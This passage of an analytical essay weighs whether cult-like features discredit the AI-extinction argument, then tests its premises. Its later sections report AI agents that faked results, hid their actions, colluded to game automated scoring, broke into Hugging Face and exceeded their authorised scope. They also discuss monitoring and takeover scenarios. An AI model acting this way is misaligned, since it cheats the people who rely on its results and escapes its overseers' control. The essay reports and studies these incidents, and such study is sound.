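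The grading still has weaknesses. The authors marked their own work and chose how to combine the measurements into one figure, and descriptive predictions give a sympathetic marker a lot of room to be generous. They could fix this by having a critic do the marking under rules both sides agreed in advance. The title also misled many readers, who took 2027 as a firm date. The authors considered it a likely year but mostly expected AGI somewhat later. Above all, the grades so far cover only how fast AI improves, and an AI could meet every one of those milestones and still be harmless.

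### The bet on human extinction

In January 2017 Yudkowsky bet Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds his fears fanciful, that unaligned AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Caplan paid $100 at once, because Yudkowsky could not collect afterwards if he turned out to be right. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date.

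The bet is very weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments on Caplan's post how it differed from any other loan, since no loan would be repaid if the world ended. Doubling $100 in thirteen years requires a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at a lower rate, a bank loan would have been a better deal than the bet, however likely he thought extinction was. He also wrote in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016, Caplan had never lost one, and he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to help humanity.

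Larger bets are better evidence of sincerity. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a second wager, with Greg Colbourn, on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn has also accepted €10,000 from another bettor on the same question, and argues that a small sum would not have the same impact. The money can show that he believes his prediction, but he could still be wrong.

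If a pessimist wins a bet on human extinction, nobody will be alive to confirm it, so people can only see forecasts of extinction fail or remain open. How much a failure should count depends on the probability the forecaster gave. If humanity survives to 2030, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 99 per cent chance would be almost completely discredited. One who gave it 10 per cent would be only slightly less credible than a rival who had called it impossible, because that forecast still gave survival a 90 per cent chance. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of extinction but gives no deadline, so he could pay Caplan in 2030 without having to change his mind.

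A commenter on Caplan's post described a better bet. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. This bet tests the central claim, that such a machine would be fatal, and doesn't penalise Yudkowsky if the machine arrives late. But it can pay out only after someone has taken the risk of building one.

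Predictions about weaker systems therefore have to provide most of the evidence, and they help only where the two sides expect different things. Such cases are hard to find. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length in 2021 before they settled on the olympiad, because they expected much the same from the next few years. Yudkowsky also believes that the decisive failure will come only once an AI is powerful enough to win, so good behaviour from earlier models need not make him any less worried. He may be right, but this leaves very little that could count against his forecast. He could make it easier to test by naming a level of ability at which he expects models to resist correction in ways that training can't remove, and by saying how much he would lower his estimate if models reached that level without resisting.

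## Does a cult-like origin count against an argument?

Hardly any evidence available today could show whether a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so critics of the rationalists often judge the warning by the people who give it, as do some of their admirers. The origin of a belief is sometimes a good reason to doubt it, but it can also have no bearing on whether the belief is true.

### From likeness to a verdict

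Thelot draws the critics' conclusion more openly than most. He writes that the AI apocalypse is no different from the ones people prophesied in the past. He infers that the warnings are therefore "of less concern" to policymakers, and that they mainly deserve attention for the old, buried fears behind them. With the assumptions he leaves unstated, his inference runs roughly as follows:

1. The warnings about AI have the same structure as older prophecies of the end of the world.
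2. Those prophecies came from people's anxieties, and they were false.
3. Beliefs with the same structure probably have the same cause.
4. So the warnings about AI probably come from the same anxieties.
5. A warning that comes from anxiety is probably false, or at least gives nobody a reason to act.
6. So policymakers should give the warnings about AI little weight.

His six-stage template supports the claim about structure, although it also fits secular disasters. The assumption that similar beliefs have similar causes is much weaker. The story of Noah and a hydrologist's flood warning both contain a deluge and advice on how to survive it, but the hydrologist based her warning on river gauge readings. Even if anxiety produced the warnings about AI, a critic would still have to explain why that makes them false.

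### The genetic fallacy

Judging a claim true or false by its origin alone is called the genetic fallacy. The term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s, when philosophers used it to mean confusing a scientific theory's logical structure with the history of how someone arrived at it (Klement, 2002, *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*). The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream. Chemists accept the ring because of later experiments.

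German scientists in the Nazi period were among the first to link smoking to cancer, and Hitler, who hated smoking, personally gave money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western governments later considered smoking bans, tobacco companies defended their business by reminding the public that such policies had started in Nazi Germany. The history was accurate, but it was not evidence against the finding that smoking causes cancer.

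Klement explains why it is harder to refute a belief by its origin than to support one. If someone with good eyesight looks at a mat in daylight and believes there is a cat on it, there probably is one, because beliefs formed this way are nearly always true. But a belief from an unreliable source isn't necessarily false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. To infer from a belief's origin that it is false, a critic has to show that the source is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such sources are rare. His examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and astrologers who make very detailed predictions about someone's life.

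Thelot's inference would work if apocalyptic movements were anti-reliable in this sense and the rationalists were one of them. This claim isn't absurd, since many predictions of the end of the world have failed. But it is a claim about track records, and psychology or literary comparison can't establish it.

### Methods that leave truth out

Many scholars whom critics cite have deliberately avoided the question of whether religious beliefs are true. Ninian Smart (1927–2001), who founded Britain's first university department of religious studies in 1967, argued for methodological agnosticism, the rule that a scholar of religion describes beliefs without judging whether they are true. A scholar who studies the Catholic Mass this way explains what worshippers think happens to the bread and wine and how it affects their lives, but doesn't say whether Christ is present. Smart was partly responding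 to the sociologist Peter Berger, who had recommended "methodological atheism", in which researchers explain religion entirely as a human product.

David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, proposed a similar rule for scientific beliefs in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Historians had tended to explain false theories by politics or prejudice and true ones by the evidence. Bloor's symmetry principle requires them to look for the same kinds of cause in both cases. Under this principle, a sociologist who traces fear of AI to friendships, grants and group houses must also look for the friendships and salaries that keep other people calm. Weber had analysed swindlers and heroes in the same way for much the same reason.

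These rules help researchers understand people they disagree with, but a researcher who sets aside the question of whether a belief is true can't then answer it. If both true and false beliefs have social causes, finding a belief's social cause doesn't show whether it is true.

The philosopher Larry Laudan rejected Bloor's approach and held that sociologists should explain a belief only when its rational merits can't. His view would suit critics of the rationalists better, because it makes a sociological explanation a sign of faulty reasoning. But the critics would have to show that the AI-risk argument lacks merit before attributing its popularity to loneliness or charisma. They therefore have to examine the argument itself under either approach.

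A recent public debate in Britain shows how easily people confuse description with judgement. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) covers the debate under a headline about whether the threat is "just a modern religious myth". Beth Singler, who took part, compared the Singularity with the Rapture, when some American Protestants expect God to lift believers into heaven. She said the issue was how people talk about the dangers of AI rather than whether AI is dangerous. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that the danger needs attention whatever religious language people use, and that politicians had failed to take such warnings seriously for a decade. The newspaper presents the two as opposing sides, but both can be right, because Singler's comparison doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

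### When a cause undermines a belief

Critics have a better argument than the genetic fallacy, because the causes of a belief can affect how far a person is entitled to hold it. White (2010) gives an example of a harmless cause in *You just believe that because*. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and that memory is also a good reason for the belief. If he had relied on a coin flip instead, the flip would have caused his belief without giving him a reason for it.

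Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of an argument that uses this difference:

- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why a person believes something.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process does not track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

A useful test of the epistemic premise is whether the person would believe the same thing if it were false. Kahane's example is a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable. She would think so even if he did the opposite, so her praise is not evidence about him.

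The causal premise is harder to establish than critics usually assume. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease drew Marx to the subject, he may have later found good reasons for his views and kept believing them for those reasons. Einstein might never have studied physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. Critics have to show that the misleading cause fully explains the belief, with no contribution from evidence.

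Brennan describes newcomers who long to join a small elite that will save the world. If that longing is the whole reason one of them believes AI will kill everyone, he would believe it even if AI were harmless, and he should stop being confident once he realises this. Another member may have heard about AI at a party with rationalist friends, then read the technical arguments and found them convincing. She is in Einstein's position. A third may have read the same arguments looking only for support. Outsiders can't easily tell the second member from the third, though it would help to know whether the third accepts equally thin evidence for conclusions she dislikes. Yudkowsky has admitted that he applied such a double standard when he was young.

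Kahane thinks debunking arguments work best where people have no further reasons to give and must rely on intuition. A critic can attack the premises of the AI-risk argument one at a time, but a person's estimate of the risk, such as a 90 per cent chance of extinction, often comes from a general impression of how the premises add up. Belonging to a frightened community could therefore distort that estimate considerably, even if the argument is sound.

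Kahane stresses that a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false or that its opposite is justified. Josh Marshall, founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, kept to this limit in September 2026 while trying to make sense of the uproar over Coxon's resignation. He grouped effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism together as "ERL" and called at least the popular versions a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". The number of AI doomers who came from that world gave him "a lot of pause", but he added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". Marshall also said that he lacked the qualifications to give definitive answers about the dangers of AI. That makes his hesitation more reasonable, because a person who can't check an argument has to consider who is making it.

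### Taking other people's word

Most voters and legislators are in Marshall's position and depend partly on testimony. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that when IBM's Deep Blue recommended a chess move, people who couldn't do the search themselves trusted the move because they understood how the program searched. He recommends giving technical arguments priority where they exist. But he concedes that where there is no clear-cut evidence, people need to pay attention to where ideas come from, and should distrust anyone with untrustworthy motives who can offer only their own authority. Nobody has evidence about superintelligence as clear as the evidence for the benzene ring, so by Yudkowsky's own standard it is legitimate to ask where the warnings came from.

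In the same essay, Yudkowsky tells readers to be extremely suspicious if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they have since rejected. He had in mind people who no longer think God wrote the Bible but still find it full of indispensable moral wisdom. The rule is awkward for Yudkowsky himself, because he has disowned everything he wrote up to 2001 but still believes, as he did then, that a superintelligence will decide the fate of the world. He can answer that he has better reasons for the belief now. Under his rule he can keep it, but he should examine it harder than his other beliefs.

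The community's way of life also affects how much weight its members' testimony deserves. If a woman's employer, landlord and friends all fear AI, she may lose a great deal by saying that she doesn't, so her agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's. The cult charge is probably most useful to the debate about AI as a reason for outsiders to discount what some members say, especially those who would find it hardest to leave.

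Agreement within a group is weaker evidence when people who disagree tend not to join, even if nobody is pressured to conform. Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan on the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Most philosophers treat it as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become philosophers. Similarly, people who find the AI-risk argument silly seldom make a career of AI safety, so it isn't surprising that most people who work in the field accept it. There is probably an opposite selection effect among people who build AI, because some who think the work could kill everyone will have refused to do it.

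### The "AI messiah"

Some critics argue from track records instead of psychology. In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Briggs (2022) imagines a man who says God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that people will all die or worse if they aren't ready, but that if they are, they will have heaven on Earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs claims that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have this form. He puts "very close to zero weight" on such arguments, because people have made many similar claims and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of worried experts would hardly change his view, since past believers could also have pointed to respected members of their communities who agreed with them.

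His argument is a reasonable place for an outsider to start. Thelot mentions a list on Wikipedia of more than 200 occasions when somebody announced that the end was near. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the warning about AI is one more item from that list. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for the chance that something will happen on the next trial after it has happened s times in n trials:

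(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.5%

So even on assumptions that favour Briggs, the chance is about one in 200, and an aircraft with that chance of crashing would never be allowed to fly.

Readers replied with examples of warnings that would have sounded just as wild but were broadly right. In 1942, a physicist might have told a friend that atomic weapons were coming and could threaten humanity's survival. In January 2020, a doctor might have asked the authorities to lock down a province to prevent millions of deaths. In 1519, two years before his capital fell, an Aztec ruler might have heard from a scout about strangers in enormous boats and dismissed the report because his priests had so often been wrong about the end of the world.

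These cases show that a long record of religious false alarms doesn't protect anyone from a new physical danger. They aren't accurate predictions of extinction, though. The atomic bomb arrived, and humanity has so far survived it. Every past prediction of extinction has failed, but that is weaker evidence against new ones than it seems, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

Briggs responded by narrowing his category to claims that a godlike creature may arrive soon and will bring heaven if people do the right things first, and death if they don't. Nearly everything in that category is religious and false, but his opponents can say that AI doesn't belong in it. They can instead group AI with technologies that experts once thought impossible, such as heavier-than-air flight, a category with a much higher success rate. Yudkowsky has called this kind of exchange "reference class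 tennis".

A reference class works well when the same process produces all its members. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They said they usually finished earlier work one day before the deadline too. Their past was a better guide than their plans because the same students were doing the same kind of task. Most entries on Thelot's list, however, come from Judaism, Christianity or Islam, and calculating a date from scripture is very different from studying how software behaves.

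Past forecasts by AI researchers make a fairer comparison, though their record is poor. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that most people in the field were disappointed with the results of the previous 25 years. Japan spent about $850 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in 1992 far short of its aims. Anyone who gives a date for superintelligence should take this history into account, along with recent cases in which AI advanced faster than specialists expected. The history is much less useful for judging claims about what a superintelligence would do, since no earlier forecast about that can be checked yet.

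The record of failed prophecies is not a good reason to dismiss climate scientists' warnings of catastrophe, because they can describe the physical process and their models have been tested. Researchers who checked 17 older climate models found that all had correctly projected warming and ten had got the rate about right. AI-risk researchers do not yet have comparable evidence.

### How far religious features should move an estimate

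Suppose a critic claims only that religious features make the AI-risk argument less likely to be correct, not that they refute it. We can estimate by how much. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Before learning anything about the community, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. She then learns that the people who warn about it have revered texts, a winter festival and a sense of mission. She thinks such a group would have a 60 per cent chance of developing these features if the danger were real, and a 90 per cent chance if it were imaginary. By Bayes' theorem:

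P(danger given features) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.87 ≈ 6.9%

Her estimate falls from 10 per cent to about 7. If she had started at 50 per cent, it would have fallen to 40. The change is small because people who face a real danger also look for company, songs and heroes. British campaigners against nuclear weapons, for example, marched together every Easter behind a symbol now famous worldwide.

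The estimate would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent only if the features were eleven times as likely in a group with an imaginary danger as in a group with a real one. If 90 per cent of groups with an imaginary danger had them, only about 8 per cent of groups facing a real one could. A critic who believes this could test it by comparing movements that formed around dangers since shown to be real, such as asbestos or AIDS, with movements whose fears came to nothing.

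The texts, the festival, the shared houses, the famous leader and the hope of utopia tend to occur together. People who live in the same houses and read the same author will probably hold festivals too, so once a critic has counted one of these features, the others add little evidence. A critic who treated all five as separate evidence, and multiplied the odds by two-thirds for each, would wrongly lower the estimate to 1.4 per cent.

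### Ten witnesses or one

Supporters of the AI-risk argument can make the same mistake when they list the eminent people who agree with them. In another example with invented numbers, ten experts all say they are alarmed. Each is twice as likely to be alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't, so an independent expert's alarm doubles the odds that it is real. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

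| Who the ten experts are | The odds are multiplied by | 10% becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reached their views independently | 1,024 | 99% |
| Three did, and the other seven repeat them | 8 | 47% |
| One did, and the other nine repeat him | 2 | 18% |
| All ten repeat someone whose belief has nothing to do with the evidence | 1 | 10% |

This is why the single-founder premise is so useful to people who make the cult charge. If everyone who fears AI learned to do so from Yudkowsky, a Turing Award winner who agrees with him adds no further evidence, and a critic who discredits him has answered all the others. Otherwise, the critic has to answer each person who reached the view independently. Hinton and Bengio gave their own technical reasons for changing their minds, and many researchers who had taken little interest in the subject before still gave a median answer of 5 per cent. The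 true multiplier is therefore probably higher than 2.

It must also be far below 1,024, because experts read the same papers, talk to the same journalists and may share a mistaken assumption about how AI will develop. The table also leaves out everyone who isn't alarmed, and an independent expert who has studied the question and remains calm should lower the odds. Ten alarmed people would be weak evidence if somebody had picked them from a thousand because they were alarmed.

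The last row shows the strongest effect the cult charge could have. If a critic proved that the whole field had copied its fear from one deluded man, the reader would return to her starting figure of 10 per cent and would still need to decide whether it was right.

The failed prophecies, like the opinions of experts who copied one another, are not all independent. Many of the 200 failed dates come from people interpreting the same few books of the Bible. If they amount to only five independent attempts, Laplace's rule gives the next prophecy a one in seven chance of being right, instead of one in 200. That is no reason to believe the next doomsday preacher, but the difference is so large that Briggs can't get a reliable figure from the formula until somebody works out how many independent tests there have been.

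### Optimists and vindicated prophets

Accelerationists, who want AI built as quickly as possible, do no better on these tests. Thelot took the promise of utopia in his template mainly from optimists, so by his reasoning governments should also give less weight to predictions that AI will end disease and scarcity. Andreessen, who called concern about AI risk a cult, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Dozens of its sentences begin "We believe". He describes deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder, and ends with a list of "patron saints". The Korea Daily reported that, in the British debate, Singler discussed how investors such as Peter Thiel blend religion with AI, and described a way of thinking in which any attempt to regulate the speed of AI development obstructs progress.

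Debunking explanations are easy to find for AI optimists as well. Andreessen, whose firm has invested heavily in AI, has a strong motive to believe that it will be good for the world, and might well believe so even if it weren't. His stake in the outcome is at least as well documented as any newcomer's wish to be a hero. But his motive doesn't make him wrong, and AI may still cure diseases. A critic who treats religious language as disqualifying in Yudkowsky but as a figure of speech in Andreessen is not applying a consistent standard.

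Yudkowsky's admirers reason from origins when they say that we should believe his other claims because he saw powerful AI coming before almost anyone else. Klement notes that if an idea's origin were irrelevant to its merit, praising the source would be as fallacious as condemning it. He also describes a politician who takes a position on gun control although it costs her campaign donations. Voters may admire her courage, but they can't infer from it that her policy is right. Similarly, we can't infer from Coxon's lost shares that Coxon is right.

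Past success can support a prediction if the forecaster has been reliable overall, but then all of Yudkowsky's forecasts have to count, including his forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Stories about vindicated prophets leave out the failures. Most educated people have heard of Ignaz Semmelweis, who was right to tell doctors in Vienna to wash their hands when his colleagues wouldn't listen, but hardly anyone can name the lone dissenters of his time who were wrong. Yudkowsky believed early that machines would become very capable, but he also predicted that they would be dangerous, and he will have been wrong about that if superintelligence arrives and leaves people unharmed.

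## What does judging the AI-risk argument itself require?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky advised donors not to fund Yudkowsky's institute. His critique dealt with AI separately from the organisation, so a reader could accept either part and reject the other. He thought the organisation had few impressive endorsements and too high an opinion of its own rationality.

Karnofsky's best-known objection to the argument was that the institute had overlooked "tool" AI. A map program finds and displays the best route but doesn't try to make anyone drive there. He thought a very powerful AI could work the same way, with people deciding what to do with its answers. Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't reliably check plans from a system much cleverer than themselves. Companies have since worked hard to build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Karnofsky was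 too hopeful about what developers would choose to build, and we can see that without knowing how well anyone ran the institute.

### Four premises

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is now the nearest thing to a standard statement of the AI-risk argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a start-up that aims to automate human work, chose to answer it because the AI safety community has no single text that everyone accepts. Some reviewers hardly discussed its reasoning. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in The New York Times. Clara Collier, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, made the more useful complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain their premises. Their case can be written as four:

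1. People can build AI far more capable than humans, and companies will do so unless somebody stops them.
2. Training methods like today's don't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
3. An AI that capable, with other goals, would have both a reason to disempower humans and the means to do it.
4. Developers would have no chance to correct the first failure of this kind.

The book also contains a long story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. In *Resources for Part II*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story "isn't a prediction". Finding an implausible step in it therefore doesn't refute a premise of their argument.

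| Premise | What a religious reading says about it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than humans can be built | Believers may trust exponential growth too readily | Progress stalls well below the level of human researchers |
| Training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals | Nothing | Developers can check a model's goals and predict how it will act with more freedom |
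| It would have reason and means to disempower humans | People may be imagining a god | Very capable agents accept shutdown, or ordinary security contains them |
| Nobody could correct the first failure | It resembles a last judgement | Fixes found on weaker systems keep working on stronger ones |

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, which sets out a similar chain, calls whether the argument succeeds "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". In MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. If the four premises are equally probable, each given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 97 per cent for the combined probability to reach 90 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the combined probability is 41 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, it is 6 per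 cent.

Yudkowsky has warned that people who split a prediction into stages often give the later stages too low a probability, because they forget to assume that the earlier ones have already happened. Even so, the arithmetic shows that a critic can refute his near-certainty without ruling out a large risk. Hubinger's estimate of more than ten per cent needs much weaker support than MIRI's.

### Can people build it?

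Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to build such an AI because executives are openly trying to, the profits would be enormous, and no known law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than brains. MIRI adds that AI has often passed human ability quickly once it came close, as the self-taught version of AlphaGo did.

Recent measurements mostly support this premise. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. This estimate rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for a Claude model evaluated in March 2026, though METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased language model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. Lermen (2026) collects predictions from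 inside the laboratories, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects a fully automated research system by 2028. Lermen also warns readers to treat such statements with care when they come from companies with something to sell.

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cheerfully accepted that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky seems like a messianic prophet. He said these resemblances no longer mattered, because people were being asked to believe only "the front-page news". But that news was about AI's ability, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both predicted a machine that could solve hard problems in mathematics. The result therefore doesn't help anyone choose between their views.

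Henry Farrell, who wrote of Silicon Valley's two warring cults, has also written about the technology itself. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, he argued in Science in 2025 that large AI models are "cultural and social technologies". On this view, a language model lets people use knowledge that many others have produced, as a library, a market or a bureaucracy does, and it is a mistake to think of it as a mind. The mathematician Nestor Guillen, whose work builds on theirs, thinks his colleagues should greet a new idea from a language model with communal pride.

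Farrell considers greater-than-human intelligence perfectly possible, but thinks present designs are very unlikely to lead to it. If superintelligence needs a quite different kind of machine, we can infer less about its goals from what we know about training today's models. That weakens the evidence for both alarm and reassurance.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that AI will transform society but expect this to take decades. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare it to electricity, which factories adopted slowly because they had to reorganise their work around it. Their case is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for AI research, because a company that develops models can use them in its own laboratory at once. AI research is where Yudkowsky and Soares expect progress to speed up.

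### Does training produce the intended goals?

Developers train a language model by running a fairly simple procedure that adjusts billions of numbers over months. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, explains that nobody can predict the model's behaviour by reading the finished numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured organisms that reproduced but led to people who crave ice cream. They argue that a company that rewards an AI for being helpful may similarly get one that wants something else that happened to earn the reward.

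Kraus answers that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and change course. Evolution also couldn't make animals want to spread their genes, because no animal had the concept. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has some representation of what people want, and further training can build on it. MIRI replies that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes.

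That reply is a good reason to be uncertain about an AI's goals, but it doesn't show that those goals will be bad. To show this, MIRI argues that most possible goals would be fatal to humans, and compares humanity's prospects to a lottery in which most tickets lose. The comparison assumes that training picks goals more or less at random, which MIRI's critics deny.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents faked results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

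The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, and that they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as part of the effort. OpenAI at first said the agents were looking for the test solutions, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked.

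The incident is strong evidence that developers can train capable agents without getting the aims they intended. But the agents' aim was close to what training rewards, a good score. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect an aim like that to become dangerous as the agents grew more capable. An engineer could just as reasonably see a flaw in how OpenAI graded its agents, which better grading might fix. We can't tell from the attack whether a stronger system would pursue such an aim for years or kill people to achieve it.

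In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was preparing to raise money at a valuation above a trillion dollars and had good reason to fix the problem quickly if it could, so the decision suggests that control is difficult. It is weak evidence about the model's goals, because an agent can exceed its scope whether it changes the wrong file or attacks another company.

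Models that behave alarmingly in a laboratory may also be playing a role. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how much such models are playing the part of a dangerous AI and how much they are thinking strategically. They add that developers who can't tell the difference will be tempted to dismiss every case. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss because the victim was real, though an agent could do real damage while treating everything as an exercise.

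### Would it have a reason and the means?

The AI-risk argument doesn't require an AI that has feelings or hates humans. MIRI illustrates this with Stockfish, the leading chess program, which protects its queen because doing so helps it win, and nobody thinks it fears losing the piece. According to the argument, an AI with almost any goal would have similar reasons to stay switched on and gain resources. Critics who say the rationalists are imagining a god may be right about some of them, but the argument starts from how a chess program behaves.

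Farrell also rejects the assumption, which he finds in talk of machine gods, that high intelligence requires strong intentions of its own. If he is right, someone could build an extremely capable system that pursues no goals. Yudkowsky and Soares need a narrower claim, that companies will build systems that do pursue goals. There is good evidence for this, since companies want agents that can finish long projects without giving up at the first obstacle. It is less clear that an agent that persists through a week of programming would also resist being switched off at the end.

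*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, concedes that humanity would lose to an AI that was smarter than any human who ever lived, could pursue long-term plans and had no particular wish for people to live happily. But the reviewer wishes Yudkowsky and Soares had done much more to defend their other assumptions. MIRI asks readers to picture such an AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, fitting about two hundred years of thinking into every week. It accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer.

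Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. Kraus argues that laboratories can better protect their models and dangerous germs, that cheap AI systems can watch more capable ones for signs of malice, and that by the time an AI could try to take over, there may be billions of other agents that don't want any single system to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that organisations will trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and that limits on access can keep people safe even if nobody solves alignment.

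The agents that attacked Hugging Face got access that nobody had granted them, so control by permission has already failed once. They also cooperated. Mother Jones describes agents that accepted failure at their own tasks for the good of what they called the swarm. Such cooperation weakens the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check. But one company had trained all of these agents and was running them on the same kind of test, and agents from rival developers might behave differently. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that OpenAI failed to isolate its agents properly, and that better isolation is the sort of remedy they recommend.

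Breaking into a company is a long way from defeating humanity, and Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it within days. Yet Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That was her impression, and nobody has a scale to check it against. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet. If they are right, the limited damage at Hugging Face is little comfort, but it is also a poor guide to how near a takeover is.

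### Would there be a second chance?

In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts on the ground. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the next seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers can't investigate a failure this way. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until it misbehaves less often, without learning why it did.

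They find a closer parallel in Titan, the tourist submersible that imploded in 2023. Its sensors had recorded a lasting change in the hull eleven months earlier, but nobody at the company understood the reading. Above all, they argue that developers can safely test only an AI that is too weak to take over. Its good behaviour is poor evidence of how an AI that could take over would behave, especially if the AI knows when people are testing it.

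Sceptics expect people to learn from smaller AI failures and correct the problems. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote this view from an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah. They answer that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that correction would fail. They also classify sceptics "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", much as some critics attribute the warnings about AI to the anxieties of the people who give them.

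Kraus makes a more specific objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between systems that are safe to study and the first one that nobody can stop. If ability rises gradually, each generation could help make the next one safe. In the LessWrong discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant granted that conditions would change but noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of a Mars spacecraft that engineers can test only on Earth. Judging which comparison is better would require knowing how AI systems change as they improve.

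It also matters how long AI stays near human ability. MIRI says that once AI can do a task at all, it soon does it far better than any person. A reader commenting on *The Problem* on LessWrong objected that AI roughly as good as people at programming, research and computer security might exist for several years before anything vastly better. A superintelligence would then arrive in a world already full of capable AI, and perhaps of laws and defences designed for it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says the core of the case is the unpredictability of a system with far more ability and freedom than it had in training, but judges the case much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

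People responded to the events of 2026 better than the book suggests they would. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the reaction to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed some of its research, strengthened its security and let outsiders investigate, and it later gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product, but this is easier than never building a dangerous system. A model that stays inside the company can still do harm, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

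Mother Jones reports that the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to search the records, because people could not have read them all in time. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

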